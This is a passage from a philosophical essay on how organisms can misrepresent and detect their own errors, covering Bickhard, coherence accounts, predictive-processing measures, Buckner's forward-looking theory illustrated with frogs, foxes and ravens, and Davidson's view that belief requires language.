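| something soft touches the tongue | holds | fails at once | fails |
| the effects of digesting food | holds | fails hours later | fails |

The frog in the philosophers' story swallows the pellet and carries on as before, which suggests that the pellet falsified none of the frog's indications. If so, the frog made no mistake on Bickhard's theory, which agrees with Fodor's remark about the pellet. Sperry's frogs with rotated eyes, however, detected their failures without learning from them, since every missed strike falsified an indication but the frogs never improved. Bickhard's criterion requires only detection, whereas some other accounts also require the system to revise itself.

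The criterion may be too easy to meet. A gas boiler makes a spark, waits for a signal from its flame sensor, and shuts itself down if the signal doesn't come. It has an indicated outcome and registers when that outcome fails to occur, yet few people would say it had been wrong about the gas supply.

Bickhard can answer with his theory of function, on which a process serves a function when it helps to maintain a system that keeps itself going, as a flame does by producing the heat it needs to burn. Catching food does this for a frog, but lighting the gas does not keep the boiler in existence. The theory doesn't depend on evolutionary history, so even the heart of a lion that had just popped into existence would serve a function. However, survival is a crude test of accuracy, since many true beliefs do nothing to keep anyone alive.

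Bickhard tries to get richer contents by linking many indications together. A child can turn a toy block over, drop it, chew it, or put it in a box and fetch it later, and each of these leads to the others. Her representation of the block is this network, which survives most things she does to the block but not burning or crushing it. If someone swapped the block for a painted sponge, the sponge might look right but wouldn't behave like the block when she dropped it. So a creature with more ways of interacting with a thing has more ways of being wrong about it, much as Dretske's rabbit could recognise a stoat by more than one route.

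### Learning and the sceptic

Bickhard's main argument for his criterion is about learning. If a system could not detect any of its representational errors, it could not use them to guide its behaviour or learn from them, and any apparent learning would have to be built in beforehand. But animals and people do learn from their errors, so they must be able to detect some of them.

This is convincing, but it applies only to creatures that learn. It doesn't rule out a creature that has false representations and never learns. It also doesn't show that a creature that learns must be able to detect errors in every kind of representation it has.

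Bickhard also borrows an old sceptical argument that nobody can detect their own errors, because nobody can step outside their own representations to compare them with the world. He uses it against theories on which content depends on causes or on history. On such a theory, he argues, a system could detect an error only by comparing what its state is supposed to represent with what is actually there, and it has no independent access to either. Learning from error would therefore be impossible. His own theory avoids the problem because the indicated state and the state that actually follows are both inside the system.

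But other theorists can use the same solution. Suppose the frog's state means "frog food" for Millikan's reasons, and also prepares the tongue for something soft. A hard pellet would then produce a mismatch that the frog could register without knowing anything about its ancestors. The mismatch would be fallible evidence that the state was false. So Bickhard has shown that a theory of content must allow for such a mechanism, but not that the mechanism gives the state its content. He also hasn't fully answered the sceptic, who can accept that some expectations fail and still ask how we know that the others succeed for the reasons we think.

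Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, gives error detection a smaller role, as one of four conditions that would justify calling part of a mechanism a representation. The part should resemble what it represents in structure, guide action, be usable when the thing itself is absent, and allow its errors to be detected. He sets these conditions because he shares the philosopher William Ramsey's worry that cognitive scientists call things representations when they are only links in a causal chain. A hiker's map meets all four conditions. Its layout matches the hills, she follows it, and she can plan a route with it at home. If it shows a bridge that isn't there, she finds out when she reaches the river, without having to check the map against an aerial view.

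Gładziejewski thinks these conditions are jointly sufficient, but he doesn't claim that each is necessary. A system that couldn't detect its errors might therefore still have representations, although we would have less reason to say so. His view fits the evidential reading of recovery better than the constitutive one.

### When two sources disagree

Bielecka and Miłkowski think that registering a discrepancy is not enough. Their example is the Watt governor, a device that controls the speed of a steam engine. Its weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, which closes the throttle. Suppose the belt driving the arms slips, so they spin as if the engine were making 90 turns a minute when it is making 120. The governor may then open the throttle when it should close it, and nothing in it can register that its measurement is wrong.

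A more advanced controller could compare two independent speed indicators. If one read 90 and the other 120, at least one would be wrong, because the engine has only one speed. Bielecka and Miłkowski say that this controller can track the accuracy of its own states, while the governor responds only to the physical effects of its states. Bielecka develops the idea in a Polish book whose title means "I Err, Therefore I Think". On her coherence account, a system can detect a misrepresentation when it registers an inconsistency in its information.

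This suggests a different answer to the sceptic. Even if a system can compare its representations only with one another, it can sometimes detect an error that way. If two of them contradict each other, one is false, whatever the world is like. The woman who measures the Müller-Lyer lines has two such representations.

However, two states can contradict each other only if they already have contents. The readings of 90 and 120 conflict because both are about the engine's speed, and they wouldn't conflict if the second dial showed the oil temperature. So inconsistency can't give states their content. Bielecka avoids this circularity by combining coherence with a function-based account of content. But if the function of the frog's state already makes it mean "food", the frog is wrong about the pellet whether or not it detects any inconsistency. Detection then shows that a system has access to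 what its states mean, but it doesn't make error possible.

### Alice at the bus stop

Bielecka and Miłkowski also argue that rational agents who fail must sometimes have misrepresented their situation. Alice, the student whose bus service ended the day before, is waiting beside a pole with no timetable because she remembers that the bus usually comes at 9:05. Applied to her, the argument is:

1. Alice is instrumentally rational, meaning that she chooses suitable means to her goals.
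2. If she is instrumentally rational and represents her situation adequately, she chooses means that are likely to work.
3. She has chosen means that are not likely to work, because no bus is coming.
4. So either she is not instrumentally rational or she does not represent her situation adequately.
5. Since she is instrumentally rational, she does not represent her situation adequately.

Premise 1 is fairly modest. Alice doesn't have to deliberate or choose the best means, and even a habit can be rational in this sense. But the premise could be false, for instance if she were drunk or delusional.

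Premise 2 allows for bad luck. If a meteor hit a bus that was on its way, waiting for it would still have been likely to work.

Premise 3 depends on what "likely" means. Given what Alice remembers, waiting is very likely to get her to the university. It is unlikely only given the cancellation, which she doesn't know about. So "likely" has to mean likely given the facts, not given her evidence, and it must mean the same in premise 2. Alice then has to know about the cancellation to represent her situation adequately.

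The argument is valid, but it shows only that Alice fails to represent her situation adequately, which would also be true if she didn't represent it at all. To show that she misrepresents it, we have to add that a false belief is the best explanation of her waiting. That is plausible for Alice, but a critic could say that a simpler creature was only following a habit that used to work.

Bielecka and Miłkowski extend the argument to processes that people are unaware of. In some experiments, people hold back a response because of a signal they don't consciously notice. If Bob, their example, gets better at such a task, mechanisms inside him are responsible. If those mechanisms are working properly and still select the wrong action, Bielecka and Miłkowski conclude that the mechanisms misrepresented the situation. They would count a failure due to brain damage as a malfunction instead. The conclusion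 has the same gap as before, although they think Bob's improvement helps to fill it, because learning from mistakes involves representing things more accurately. A sceptic about representation might say that only the strength of some connections had changed.

Neither version of the argument requires the agent to detect an inconsistency. At nine o'clock Alice is already wrong about the bus, even though her beliefs may all be consistent.

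### Misrepresentation in a predictive model

Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, propose a way to measure misrepresentation. They start from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce prediction error, the difference between the input it expected and what it received. If this theory is right, the brain registers failed expectations all the time.

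Suppose that an animal hears a bark-like sound from behind a wall. Kiefer and Hohwy's measure uses these symbols:

- *h* is a hypothesis about what caused the input, such as "dog" or "sheep".
- *e* is the evidence, which here is the sound.
- *p*(*h*|*e*) is the probability of the hypothesis given the sound, according to the animal's *generative model*, its internal model of how causes produce sensory input.
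- *q*(*h*) is the probability that the animal's working estimate gives the hypothesis. The animal needs this estimate because working out *p*(*h*|*e*) exactly is often too difficult.

Misrepresentation is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the estimate and the model:

KL(*q*(*h*) ‖ *p*(*h*|*e*)) = Σ *q*(*h*) · log [*q*(*h*) / *p*(*h*|*e*)]

The Σ means we add up the results for all the hypotheses. The total is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and positive otherwise. Kiefer and Hohwy call this a measure of internal misrepresentation. For objective misrepresentation they propose KL(*p*(*h*|*e*) ‖ *c*(*h*)), where *c*(*h*) stands for the probabilities that hold in the environment itself.

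Imagine a farm on which most of the bark-like sounds come from sheep with a cough. The numbers are invented:

| Source of the probabilities | Dog | Sheep |
|---|---|---|
| the animal's working estimate (*q*) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| the animal's generative model (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| the farm itself (*c*) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With natural logarithms, the internal misrepresentation is 0.31 and the objective misrepresentation is 1.76. The animal can reduce the internal figure to zero by changing its estimate to match its model. The objective figure stays at 1.76, but the estimate becomes more wrong about the sheep, because its divergence from the facts rises from 0.75 to 1.76.

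Kiefer and Hohwy say that the internal measure is available from the "animal's perspective" and the objective one is not. Even the internal one is available only in a limited sense. The animal uses an estimate because it can't easily calculate *p*(*h*|*e*), so it can't easily calculate how far the estimate is from *p*(*h*|*e*) either. But the following equation holds:

log *p*(*e*) = KL(*q*(*h*) ‖ *p*(*h*|*e*)) + *L*, where *L* = Σ *q*(*h*) · log [*p*(*e*, *h*) / *q*(*h*)]

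Here *p*(*e*) is the model's probability for the sound, and *p*(*e*, *h*) is its probability for the sound and the hypothesis together. Once the animal has heard the sound, *p*(*e*) is fixed, so any change to the estimate that raises *L* lowers the divergence by the same amount. The animal can therefore reduce its internal misrepresentation without knowing how large it is.

Kiefer and Hohwy accept that the internal measure is relative to the animal's own model, but they expect it to track the objective measure over time because the input that trains the model comes from the world. If the animal later sees a sheep coughing, for example, its model should improve. But this works only if some input distinguishes the two causes. Kiefer and Hohwy admit that different causes could in principle produce exactly the same pattern of input, though they think the chance is negligible in practice. The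 flies and pellets in the philosophers' story are meant to be such a case.

Kiefer and Hohwy also have an unusual response to the disjunction problem. In poor light, the hypothesis "dog or sheep" may predict a sheep's appearance just as well as the hypothesis "sheep", but it does worse in the long run. If dogs are about 50 centimetres tall and sheep about 80, a model that treats them as one kind of animal will predict a typical height of about 65 centimetres, which hardly any of them have. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that using such a hypothesis involves misrepresentation, even though every sheep is a dog or a sheep.

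By the same reasoning, a frog would be wrong to treat flies and pellets as one kind of thing if it could sense some difference between them, perhaps with its tongue. But Kiefer and Hohwy are measuring how well the frog's whole model fits the world, which is a slightly different question from whether the frog has misapplied a particular state. They accept that their view leaves no deep difference between ignorance and misrepresentation. This is a problem for the view, because never having heard of sheep is different from mistaking one for a dog.

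### Which representation was at fault?

If no bus has come by half past nine, Alice knows that something is wrong, but not what. The service may have ended, the bus may be late, her watch may be fast, or she may be at the wrong stop. Bickhard says only that a failed interaction shows that at least one presupposition was false. Experiments raise a similar problem in the philosophy of science, because they test a theory only together with assumptions about the equipment.

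The problem affects models as well as single beliefs. Kiefer and Hohwy distinguish a model whose structure is wrong from a good model that someone misapplies, as when a hiker mistakes her position on an accurate map. If she finds no bridge where she expected one, the map could be wrong, or she could be wrong about where she is on it. Similarly, a frog that closes its mouth on nothing may have misjudged what was there, how far away it was, or how to aim its tongue. The failure alone doesn't show that the frog's visual state was false, let alone that the state meant "fly".

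Bickhard can fairly reply that he asked only for a system to detect that it had made an error, not to locate the error. But a system can often locate it too. Alice can check her watch against her phone, and a controller with three speed indicators can discount the one that disagrees with the other two.

Predictive systems also have a rule for deciding how far to blame the expectation and how far to blame the input. In the simple case that Kiefer and Hohwy describe, the system changes its estimate by this fraction of the prediction error:

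π*ₗ* / (π*ₚ* + π*ₗ*)

Here π*ₚ* is the precision of the system's prior expectation and π*ₗ* is the precision of the new input. Precision is the inverse of variance, so it is high when values are tightly clustered. Suppose an animal expects a dog to be 10 metres away but hears it at 14, and the expectation is three times as precise as the sound. The animal will move its estimate by a quarter of the difference, to 11 metres, and treat the rest as noise. If the dog has in fact moved, this correction is too small. A more complex model can estimate when dogs are likely to move and give the new sound more weight at those times.

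Such methods can misidentify the source of an error, but a system can recover without being certain of the source. The objection is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to determine a state's content from a single failure.

### Agreement without truth

It is harder to answer the objection that a system's states can all agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose that two sensors each report whether an engine is running too fast, and that they are as likely to be wrong when it is as when it isn't. If the engine is equally likely to be too fast or not, the value of their agreement depends on how they are related to each other and to the engine:

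| The two sensors | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|
| each right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 99% |
| each right 90% of the time, always wrong together | 90% |
| each right 40% of the time, with independent errors | 31% |

As with Squint, a second sensor doesn't help if the same things cause errors in both, and if both are unreliable, their agreement can be misleading. The system can't rule out either problem just by checking that the sensors agree. It could add another sensor, but that one could have the same problems.

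Several philosophers discussed this in commentaries on Bielecka's book in the journal *Avant*. Gładziejewski (2020), in *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy*, extends her idea by suggesting that minds use coherence to detect errors and also to decide which representations to acquire and which to give up. He then considers cases in perception, the control of movement, memory and the reduction of cognitive dissonance where making representations more coherent seems to systematically produce false ones. For instance, a smoker who knows the risks might make his beliefs fit his behaviour by deciding that doctors exaggerate.

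Gładziejewski argues that such cases are not real counterexamples, because coherence is a guide to truth only when other things are equal. This defence is reasonable, and the smoker may have achieved coherence only by ignoring some of the evidence. But the things that must be equal include the reliability and independence of the sources, which depend on how the system is related to the world.

Memory is a particularly difficult case. *The coherence conception of representational error* (2020) examines Bielecka's account in light of research on how false memories form. Someone whose relatives often talked about a childhood trip might remember it even though it never happened. Her memory would agree with their stories, but only because it came from them, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

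On Bielecka's account, a state's function helps to determine its content, and the world determines whether that content is accurate. Coherence explains only how the system might find out whether it is accurate, so she doesn't have to say that coherence makes a representation true. The objection therefore shows only that a system can't detect some of its errors, which are still errors.

This reply depends heavily on the function-based part of Bielecka's theory, which Piekarski (2020), in *Normative Representational Mechanisms and Coherence-Based Account of System-Detectable Error*, thinks is incomplete. He argues that function-based accounts struggle with what he calls the problems of attribution and the observer, and he proposes supplementing her theory with standards that belong to the mechanisms themselves. Bickhard similarly worries that a function based on history exists only for an observer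 who knows that history. If Bickhard is right, a frog might register a conflict between its eyes and its tongue, but the eyes would be the ones in error only for an observer.

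## Recovery as revising the representation

When a frog's eyes and tongue conflict, what the frog does afterwards might settle which was wrong, even though the conflict alone doesn't. If the frog becomes harder to fool by eye but still spits out whatever feels wrong, it has in effect treated its eyes as the source of the error. Buckner bases a theory of content on such changes. He thinks that what a state represents depends on the direction in which the creature's learning from its errors is changing that state.

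### A dilemma for Dretske's later theory

Buckner starts from the theory in Dretske's *Explaining Behavior*, which relies on learning by reward. Suppose a young bird has a neural state that tends to occur when flies are about. Pecking in that state often brings food, so learning gives the state control over pecking. Learning does this because of something the state indicated, and according to Dretske, the state now has the function of indicating that thing. A passing fly triggers today's peck, but the state leads to pecking because of its past connection with flies.

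How closely did the state have to go with flies while the bird was learning? Suppose that it occurred 100 times, with these invented figures:

| What was in front of the bird | Times out of 100 |
|---|---|
| a small dark moving speck | 100 |
| prey | 90 |
| a fly | 80 |
| a housefly | 60 |

If a state *N* has to indicate its content *F* perfectly, so that *P*(*F*|*N*) = 1, only "small dark moving speck" qualifies as the content. The content is then definite, but the bird made no errors while it was learning, and it can be wrong only if it later moves to a place where other things trigger the state. Buckner finds this unrealistic. Animals make many mistakes as they learn, because few natural signals are perfectly reliable. Learning also has no clear end, since experts can keep improving for decades.

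Requiring a strict correlation leaves no realistic room for error. A looser one lets the bird make mistakes from the start, but then all four contents qualify, because each goes with food to some degree. Reward doesn't determine which of them the bird's state has, so there is no definite content for the bird to be wrong about. Dretske could pick the one that goes with food most closely, but then every state that helps an animal find a meal would tend to mean "food".

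### Where the learning is heading

Buckner's way out is to look forward. A state *N* may at present respond to a cluster of features *F*. Its content in an environment *E* is the property *F*⁺ that meets this condition:

if error-correcting learning works properly and changes *N* at all, it will very probably make *N* a better indicator of *F*⁺ in *E*.

The bird's state may respond to any small dark speck and still mean "fly", if the bird's mistakes tend to push the state towards responding only to flies. The content can therefore be more specific than what the bird can now tell apart, but not more specific than what it could learn to track. The state can't mean "fly on a Tuesday", because nothing in the bird's experience would push it towards responding only to flies on Tuesdays. This idea develops Dretske's 1986 suggestion about a growing list of cues, which Buckner thinks was closer to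 the truth than Dretske's 1988 theory.

He offers this as an account only of forward-looking content, which is the third tier of content. Natural selection may give states a first, basic tier, and simple learning by association a second. Language and culture may add a fourth.

To show how such learning could work, Buckner uses a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory, by Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers. It is an artificial neural network that learns to predict its own input:

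1. The network receives signals from several senses, which other parts of the brain have already processed.
2. The signals pass through a middle layer that has fewer units than the input. Clusters of activity patterns in this layer are the vehicles.
3. From the pattern in the middle layer, the network predicts the next input.
4. It measures the distance between its prediction and the input that arrives.
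5. It adjusts its connections to make similar errors less likely.

When two things that the network treats alike turn out to predict different outcomes, it moves their patterns apart, which Gluck and Myers call *predictive differentiation*. The small middle layer has no room for a separate pattern for every combination of features, so the network also merges combinations that predict the same outcomes (*redundancy compression*). The psychologist William James described an example of differentiation in 1890. Claret and Burgundy tasted almost the same to him at first, but after practice at matching the taste to the label, he could tell them apart.

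Such changes tend to stabilize. Feathers, quacking and webbed feet occur together because ducks have all three, so a pattern that tracks ducks predicts well and needs little correction. Buckner calls these stable end points *attractors*. A pattern close enough to an attractor will very probably move closer with further revisions, just as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the slope. For simple animals, he expects most attractors to correspond to natural kinds, such as species.

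No teacher tells the network which answer was right. A teacher would need to know already that the state ought to mean "duck", so the theory would be assuming what it has to explain.

### A decoy duck and a big kitty

One of Buckner's examples is a plastic decoy. Suppose that a young fox sees one on a pond. The sight sets off its duck state, which earlier experience has linked with other features, so the fox expects those features too. The numbers here are invented, and the total is the sum of the squared differences between what the fox expects and what it finds:

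| Feature | Expected | Decoy | Real duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck-shaped outline | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| floats | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| quacks | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| flies off when the fox comes near | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total error** | | 1.46 | 0.06 |

The fox only has to register that the expected quacking and flight didn't come. It doesn't need to know that the object is a decoy, or even that decoys exist. The network can then give quacking more weight and the outline less. After several disappointments, a silent outline may no longer trigger the state, while ducks still do. If the learning was heading toward this result, the state meant "duck" all along, and the fox was wrong about the first decoy.

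A prediction error can occur without a misrepresentation, though. A sick duck that neither quacked nor flew would also produce an error of 1.46, even though the fox would be right about it. Buckner can accept this because he treats a failed prediction as evidence of a mistake, not proof.

Buckner's other example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw her first tiger at a zoo and called it a big kitty. She knew a lot about domestic cats but could not yet tell them from tigers. If her concept covered everything she would apply it to, it meant something like "cat or tiger or lion", and her remark was correct. But then it is hard to give the natural explanation of her remark, that the tiger looked to her like a cat. Children reliably learn to tell the two apart, so Buckner concludes that her concept already meant "cat".

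A reviewer asked why the concept might not be developing toward "tiger" instead. Buckner replies that this depends on which change is by far the most likely. He adds that a concept could lie midway between two attractors and split in two. A child's concept might be in this position at age three, he says, but not at five.

A further difficulty is that zoologists class tigers as cats, and many adults call them big cats. The girl will probably end up with one concept for pets and another for the whole cat family. She was wrong about the tiger if her "kitty" concept develops into the first, and right if it develops into the second. The theory gives an answer only if one outcome is much more likely than the other. Which one is more likely may depend on how the adults around her talk. If so, her concept, like Putnam's concept of an elm, depends partly on other people.

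### The verdict on the frog

Buckner notes that his requirement is stronger than Bielecka and Miłkowski's. They require only that a creature can detect its error, while he also requires a disposition to revise the representation so that the error becomes less likely. Sperry's frogs with rotated eyes, which never learned from their misses, would therefore not meet Buckner's requirement.

His verdict on the frog that snaps at pellets assumes, following Neander, that frogs respond inflexibly to lures, and also that they can't learn from repeated evidence that the lures aren't flies. If so, the frog's state has no forward-looking content, and neither do the magnets in Dretske's bacteria. As he puts it, "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". The state could still have the more basic content that comes from natural selection. But toads learn to refuse bumblebees after a sting, so he may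 be wrong to assume that frogs and toads can't learn.

### What chimpanzees and ravens know about seeing

Psychologists who study animals have a dispute like the one about the frog. Some think chimpanzees can represent what another animal sees, and others think chimpanzees represent only some outward sign of it.

The best-known experiments appeared in 2000 in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, by Hare, Call and colleagues. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room in which an experimenter placed two pieces of food. The dominant usually took any food it could see. When one piece lay behind a barrier where only the subordinate could see it, the subordinate went for that piece much more often than for the one in the open. The experimenters gave the subordinates a small head start, and on some trials kept the dominant's door shut, so the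 subordinates weren't just reacting to what the dominant did.

In a follow-up, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello varied what the dominant had seen earlier. Eight of the nine subordinates got the food more often when the dominant had not watched the experimenters hide it. But when the experimenters hid two pieces and the dominant watched them hide only one, the subordinates showed no consistent preference for either piece.

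Not everyone could repeat the original result. In eight experiments reported in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) found that subordinates again got more hidden food than visible food, but did not reliably choose the hidden piece. A subordinate could get more hidden food simply because the dominant had already taken the visible food. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello later found the preference again in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, but it depended heavily on the space in which the animals competed.

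Even a perfectly reliable result would not settle the dispute. Sceptics such as Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argue that the subordinate may represent only the dominant's *line of gaze*, a straight line from its head or eyes to the first opaque object. This is a more modest content than *seeing*. Buckner proposes to decide between the two by testing what an animal can learn. If its state is being revised towards representing seeing, the animal should be able to learn new signs of seeing that don't involve gaze, and apply to them what it already knows about onlookers.

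Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tested this with ten hand-raised ravens. Ravens hide food and steal from one another's stores, and these birds could hide cheese and dog food in one of two adjoining rooms. The experiment had three stages:

1. Each bird hid food while another raven was next door. When the windows between the rooms were open, birds finished hiding food sooner and came back less often to improve the hiding place than when wooden covers blocked the view.
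2. Each bird then learned to look through a peephole in one of the covers. It watched a person hide cheese next door and went round to find it. One raven was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out.
3. The other nine hid food with the windows covered and one peephole open. There was no bird next door, only a loudspeaker that played a raven's calls and wingbeats.

In the last stage, the ravens could not see anyone's gaze, and they had never hidden food beside an open peephole before. Yet they finished hiding food sooner than when the peepholes were shut (judging by the statistics, all nine did) and came back less often to hide it better. Neither measure differed significantly from the open-window trials, but nine birds are too few to rule out a difference, and the difference in speed was close to significance (*P* = 0.08). The ravens also didn't seem to work out which parts of the room someone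 could see through the peephole. On average they hid 2.8 items out of its view and 1.8 within it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Buckner explains the result by redundancy compression. The ravens discovered that looking through a peephole, like watching in the open, gave them a chance to steal. Their brains merged the two situations because both predicted the same outcome, and what the birds knew about one then carried over to the other. He thinks such sudden mergers may be what people call insight. Oedipus, for example, quickly revised his view of his wife Jocasta when he learned that she was his mother. Surprise causes the brain to release acetylcholine, a chemical that makes such rapid learning easier.

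Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020), in *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*, reply that the ravens needed only geometry. A raven hears another bird next door. If the peephole is open, some places next door have a clear path to the food, and the other bird could be in one of them, so the raven doesn't linger. Nothing in this explanation involves seeing. They also point out that only birds that had passed the peephole training took the test, so nobody knows whether the training was necessary. This matters because if untrained ravens behaved the same way, the experiment would not show that ravens had learned a new sign of seeing.

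Buckner's own theory makes the geometrical explanation harder to dismiss. James asked whether we would ever distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. Similarly, if every raven with a clear path to a store of food can also see it, "clear path" and "seeing" predict the same thefts, so nothing would shift a raven's state towards one and away from the other. The two differ only in unusual cases, such as when a rival is blind. If a raven learned that it could safely ignore a blind bird with a clear path to its food, that would be much better evidence that it represents seeing.

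Other designs come closer to such a test. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* traces the peephole experiment to a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. Chimpanzees would try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, and then meet other chimpanzees wearing them. From outside, only colour would distinguish the two pairs. Karg (2015) describes a similar experiment with infants. Some had worn an opaque blindfold and others a trick one that they could see through. When a blindfolded experimenter turned towards an object, the infants who had worn the opaque kind followed her gaze less. Her head pointed the same way for both groups, so the infants must have used their own experience of the blindfold. A sceptic could still say that they had learned only which cloth blocks a path, and Kuznar and colleagues doubt that any current method could show that an animal represents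 seeing.

### Circularity, backward causation and arbitrary revision

Buckner's definition can look circular, because the content of a state depends on how the system corrects its errors, but an error seems to be a case in which the content doesn't fit. He answers that the system never has to compare the world with the content its learning is heading for. The fox compares the quacking it expected with the silence it heard, and its state for quacking gets its content more simply, from selection or association.

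That removes the circle, but the simpler contents still need explaining, and they may be as indeterminate as the frog's. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related objection, that function-based and predictive theories assume states that already have content. Buckner could reply that a network can measure the distance between two patterns of activity whether or not they mean anything. But he would have to explain why that distance is evidence of misrepresentation, and not just a physical difference like the one that shuts down a gas boiler.

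The charge of backward causation is easier to answer, because the theory requires only a present tendency to change in a certain way. A girl's concept can mean "cat" now because of that tendency, so changes that will happen next year don't have to affect what it means today. Similarly, a glass is fragile now because of its present structure, whatever happens to it later. The error signal doesn't depend on the future either, because the brain computes it from present input and past associations.

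Another worry is that any change the system makes will count as correct. Buckner replies that single revisions can be mistaken, because only the stable outcome of learning sets the standard for correctness. If the fox reacted to the silent decoy by giving more weight to floating, it would keep making bad predictions, and the change probably wouldn't last. This standard is better than relying on a single disposition to correct, since Smith's "correction" of 38 to 28 would not survive much counting of beans. But the account then depends on whether learning tends to reach the right stable outcome.

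The definition also requires that learning work properly, and Buckner needs to explain what that means. The usual answer is that learning works properly when it does what it evolved to do, which makes the definition depend on history again. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, rely on history from the start. They apply Millikan's theory to a predictive brain and argue that its predictions represent states of the world, while its error signals represent how far off the predictions were. A rat's model of a lever, for example, has the function of representing the lever accurately because doing so has helped the rat get food. So a brain's learning from prediction error is not in itself a reason to prefer a forward-looking theory. But relying on history may not work better, since Papic (2025), in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, argues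 that function-based theories still fail to give states determinate contents.

### When the environment teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose a frog that can learn is moved from a pond to a tank where flies taste bitter and pellets taste of meat. Its errors there will push its state towards pellets. By Buckner's definition, the state therefore means "pellet" in the tank, even before the frog has tasted anything. Snapping at a fly there would be a mistake, although the same snap was correct in the pond that morning.

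Buckner could avoid this result by appealing to what he calls the "likeliest stable future". If the frog will be back in its pond by evening, the tank is only an interruption. But if it will spend the rest of its life in the tank, the pond is relevant only as part of the frog's history.

Learning can also stop too soon. The toads that refused bumblebees after a sting also refused harmless robber flies. A toad that avoids robber flies never finds out that they are harmless, so it has no prediction error to learn from. Its state may therefore end up representing "bumblebee-looking thing", in which case the theory implies that the toad is right about the robber fly. Many human fears last for the same reason, since someone who avoids all dogs will not discover that most of them are friendly. To say that the toad or the person is mistaken, Buckner would have to consider what they would learn if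 they explored more. He gives exploration an important role in learning, but he would need to say how much of it to assume, and I don't think his definition determines that.

### Animals that never get the chance to learn

A fox cub that drowns while swimming out to a decoy will never revise its duck state. The words "if it is revised at all" in the definition cover this case. Buckner requires only that the cub has learned enough about ducks to bring its state within reach of the attractor. A cub on its first day out may not have learned that much, in which case its state may not yet mean "duck". That seems acceptable for a concept the cub has barely begun to learn.

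A creature that loses the ability to learn is a harder case. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form very few new memories, but he still understood the words he already knew, and presumably he could still have mistaken a cow for a horse. If content depended on revision by the hippocampus, some of his concepts would have lost their content during the operation. Buckner can reply that other parts of the brain probably learn from prediction error too. He could also ask how Molaison's concepts would have changed if his learning had worked properly, but that means considering a brain he no longer had.

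Buckner thinks that if a creature can't do better even with plenty of evidence of its mistakes, scientists shouldn't ascribe to it contents more ambitious than its best discriminations support. Otherwise, experiments couldn't settle disputes like the one about chimpanzees. This is a good reason for scientists to be cautious, but the creature might still have more ambitious contents that no such experiment would reveal.

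## Recovery as understanding that one was wrong

Buckner's fox can revise its duck state after meeting a plastic decoy without thinking that it was wrong about the decoy. On the most demanding view of error, a creature can be wrong only if it can grasp the difference between how it took things to be and how they are, so such a fox was never wrong. Donald Davidson, in *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, adds that nobody would have the idea of being wrong without communicating with others. If both claims are true, frogs, foxes and newborn babies are never mistaken.

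### From belief to language

Davidson argued for this view in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). His argument concerns *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
3. A belief is something that can be true or false, so a creature with the concept of a belief grasps the contrast between what it believes and what is the case.
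4. Only a creature that communicates in a language grasps that contrast.
5. Therefore, only creatures with a language have propositional attitudes.

A false belief is still a belief, so creatures without a language can't have false beliefs either.

Davidson leads up to the argument with a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm about a dog chasing a cat. The dog doesn't see the cat swerve, and barks up an oak while the cat sits in a maple. Malcolm thought the dog believed that the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson can't make sense of the question whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. He also doubts that a dog knows enough about trees, for instance that they need water or can burn, to have beliefs about them. But he admits that these doubts suggest only that there can't be much thought without language.

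Davidson's argument for premise 2 relies on surprise. Suppose a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised about the coin, he must notice that what he believed differs from what he found, which requires a belief about a belief. Being startled is different, since a loud bang can startle a creature that has no beliefs. Davidson thinks that any believer must have many beliefs, and that nobody could have that many without being open to some surprises like the man's.

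Premise 4 has the least support. People who understand each other must be able to think about the same things even when they disagree, so each has the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what either of them thinks. That makes language sufficient for grasping the contrast. Davidson also needs language to be necessary, but he admits, "I do not know how to show this," and offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance, while someone free to move could find the distance by getting a second line of sight and seeing where the lines cross. Two people who talk about an object provide the two lines for each other, which Davidson calls *triangulation*. *Language and Thought (2013)* objects that we interpret nonlinguistic utterances before linguistic ones, as a parent presumably does with a baby's cry, so interpretation can't depend on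 language from the start.

### Surprise in babies and monkeys

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that Davidson's reasoning seems to work only because "the concept of a belief" can mean several things:

| What having the concept involves | Does every believer have it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| understanding that others can have false beliefs | no, because two-year-olds say what they believe but usually fail tests of this until about four | perhaps, though some experiments suggest that infants understand it |
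| attributing mental states to oneself or others | nobody has shown this | probably not, because some monkeys and apes seem to do it |
| grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | plausibly | no, because babies and monkeys can be surprised |

Premise 2 is plausible only if the concept is undemanding, and premise 4 only if it is demanding. No single reading makes both true.

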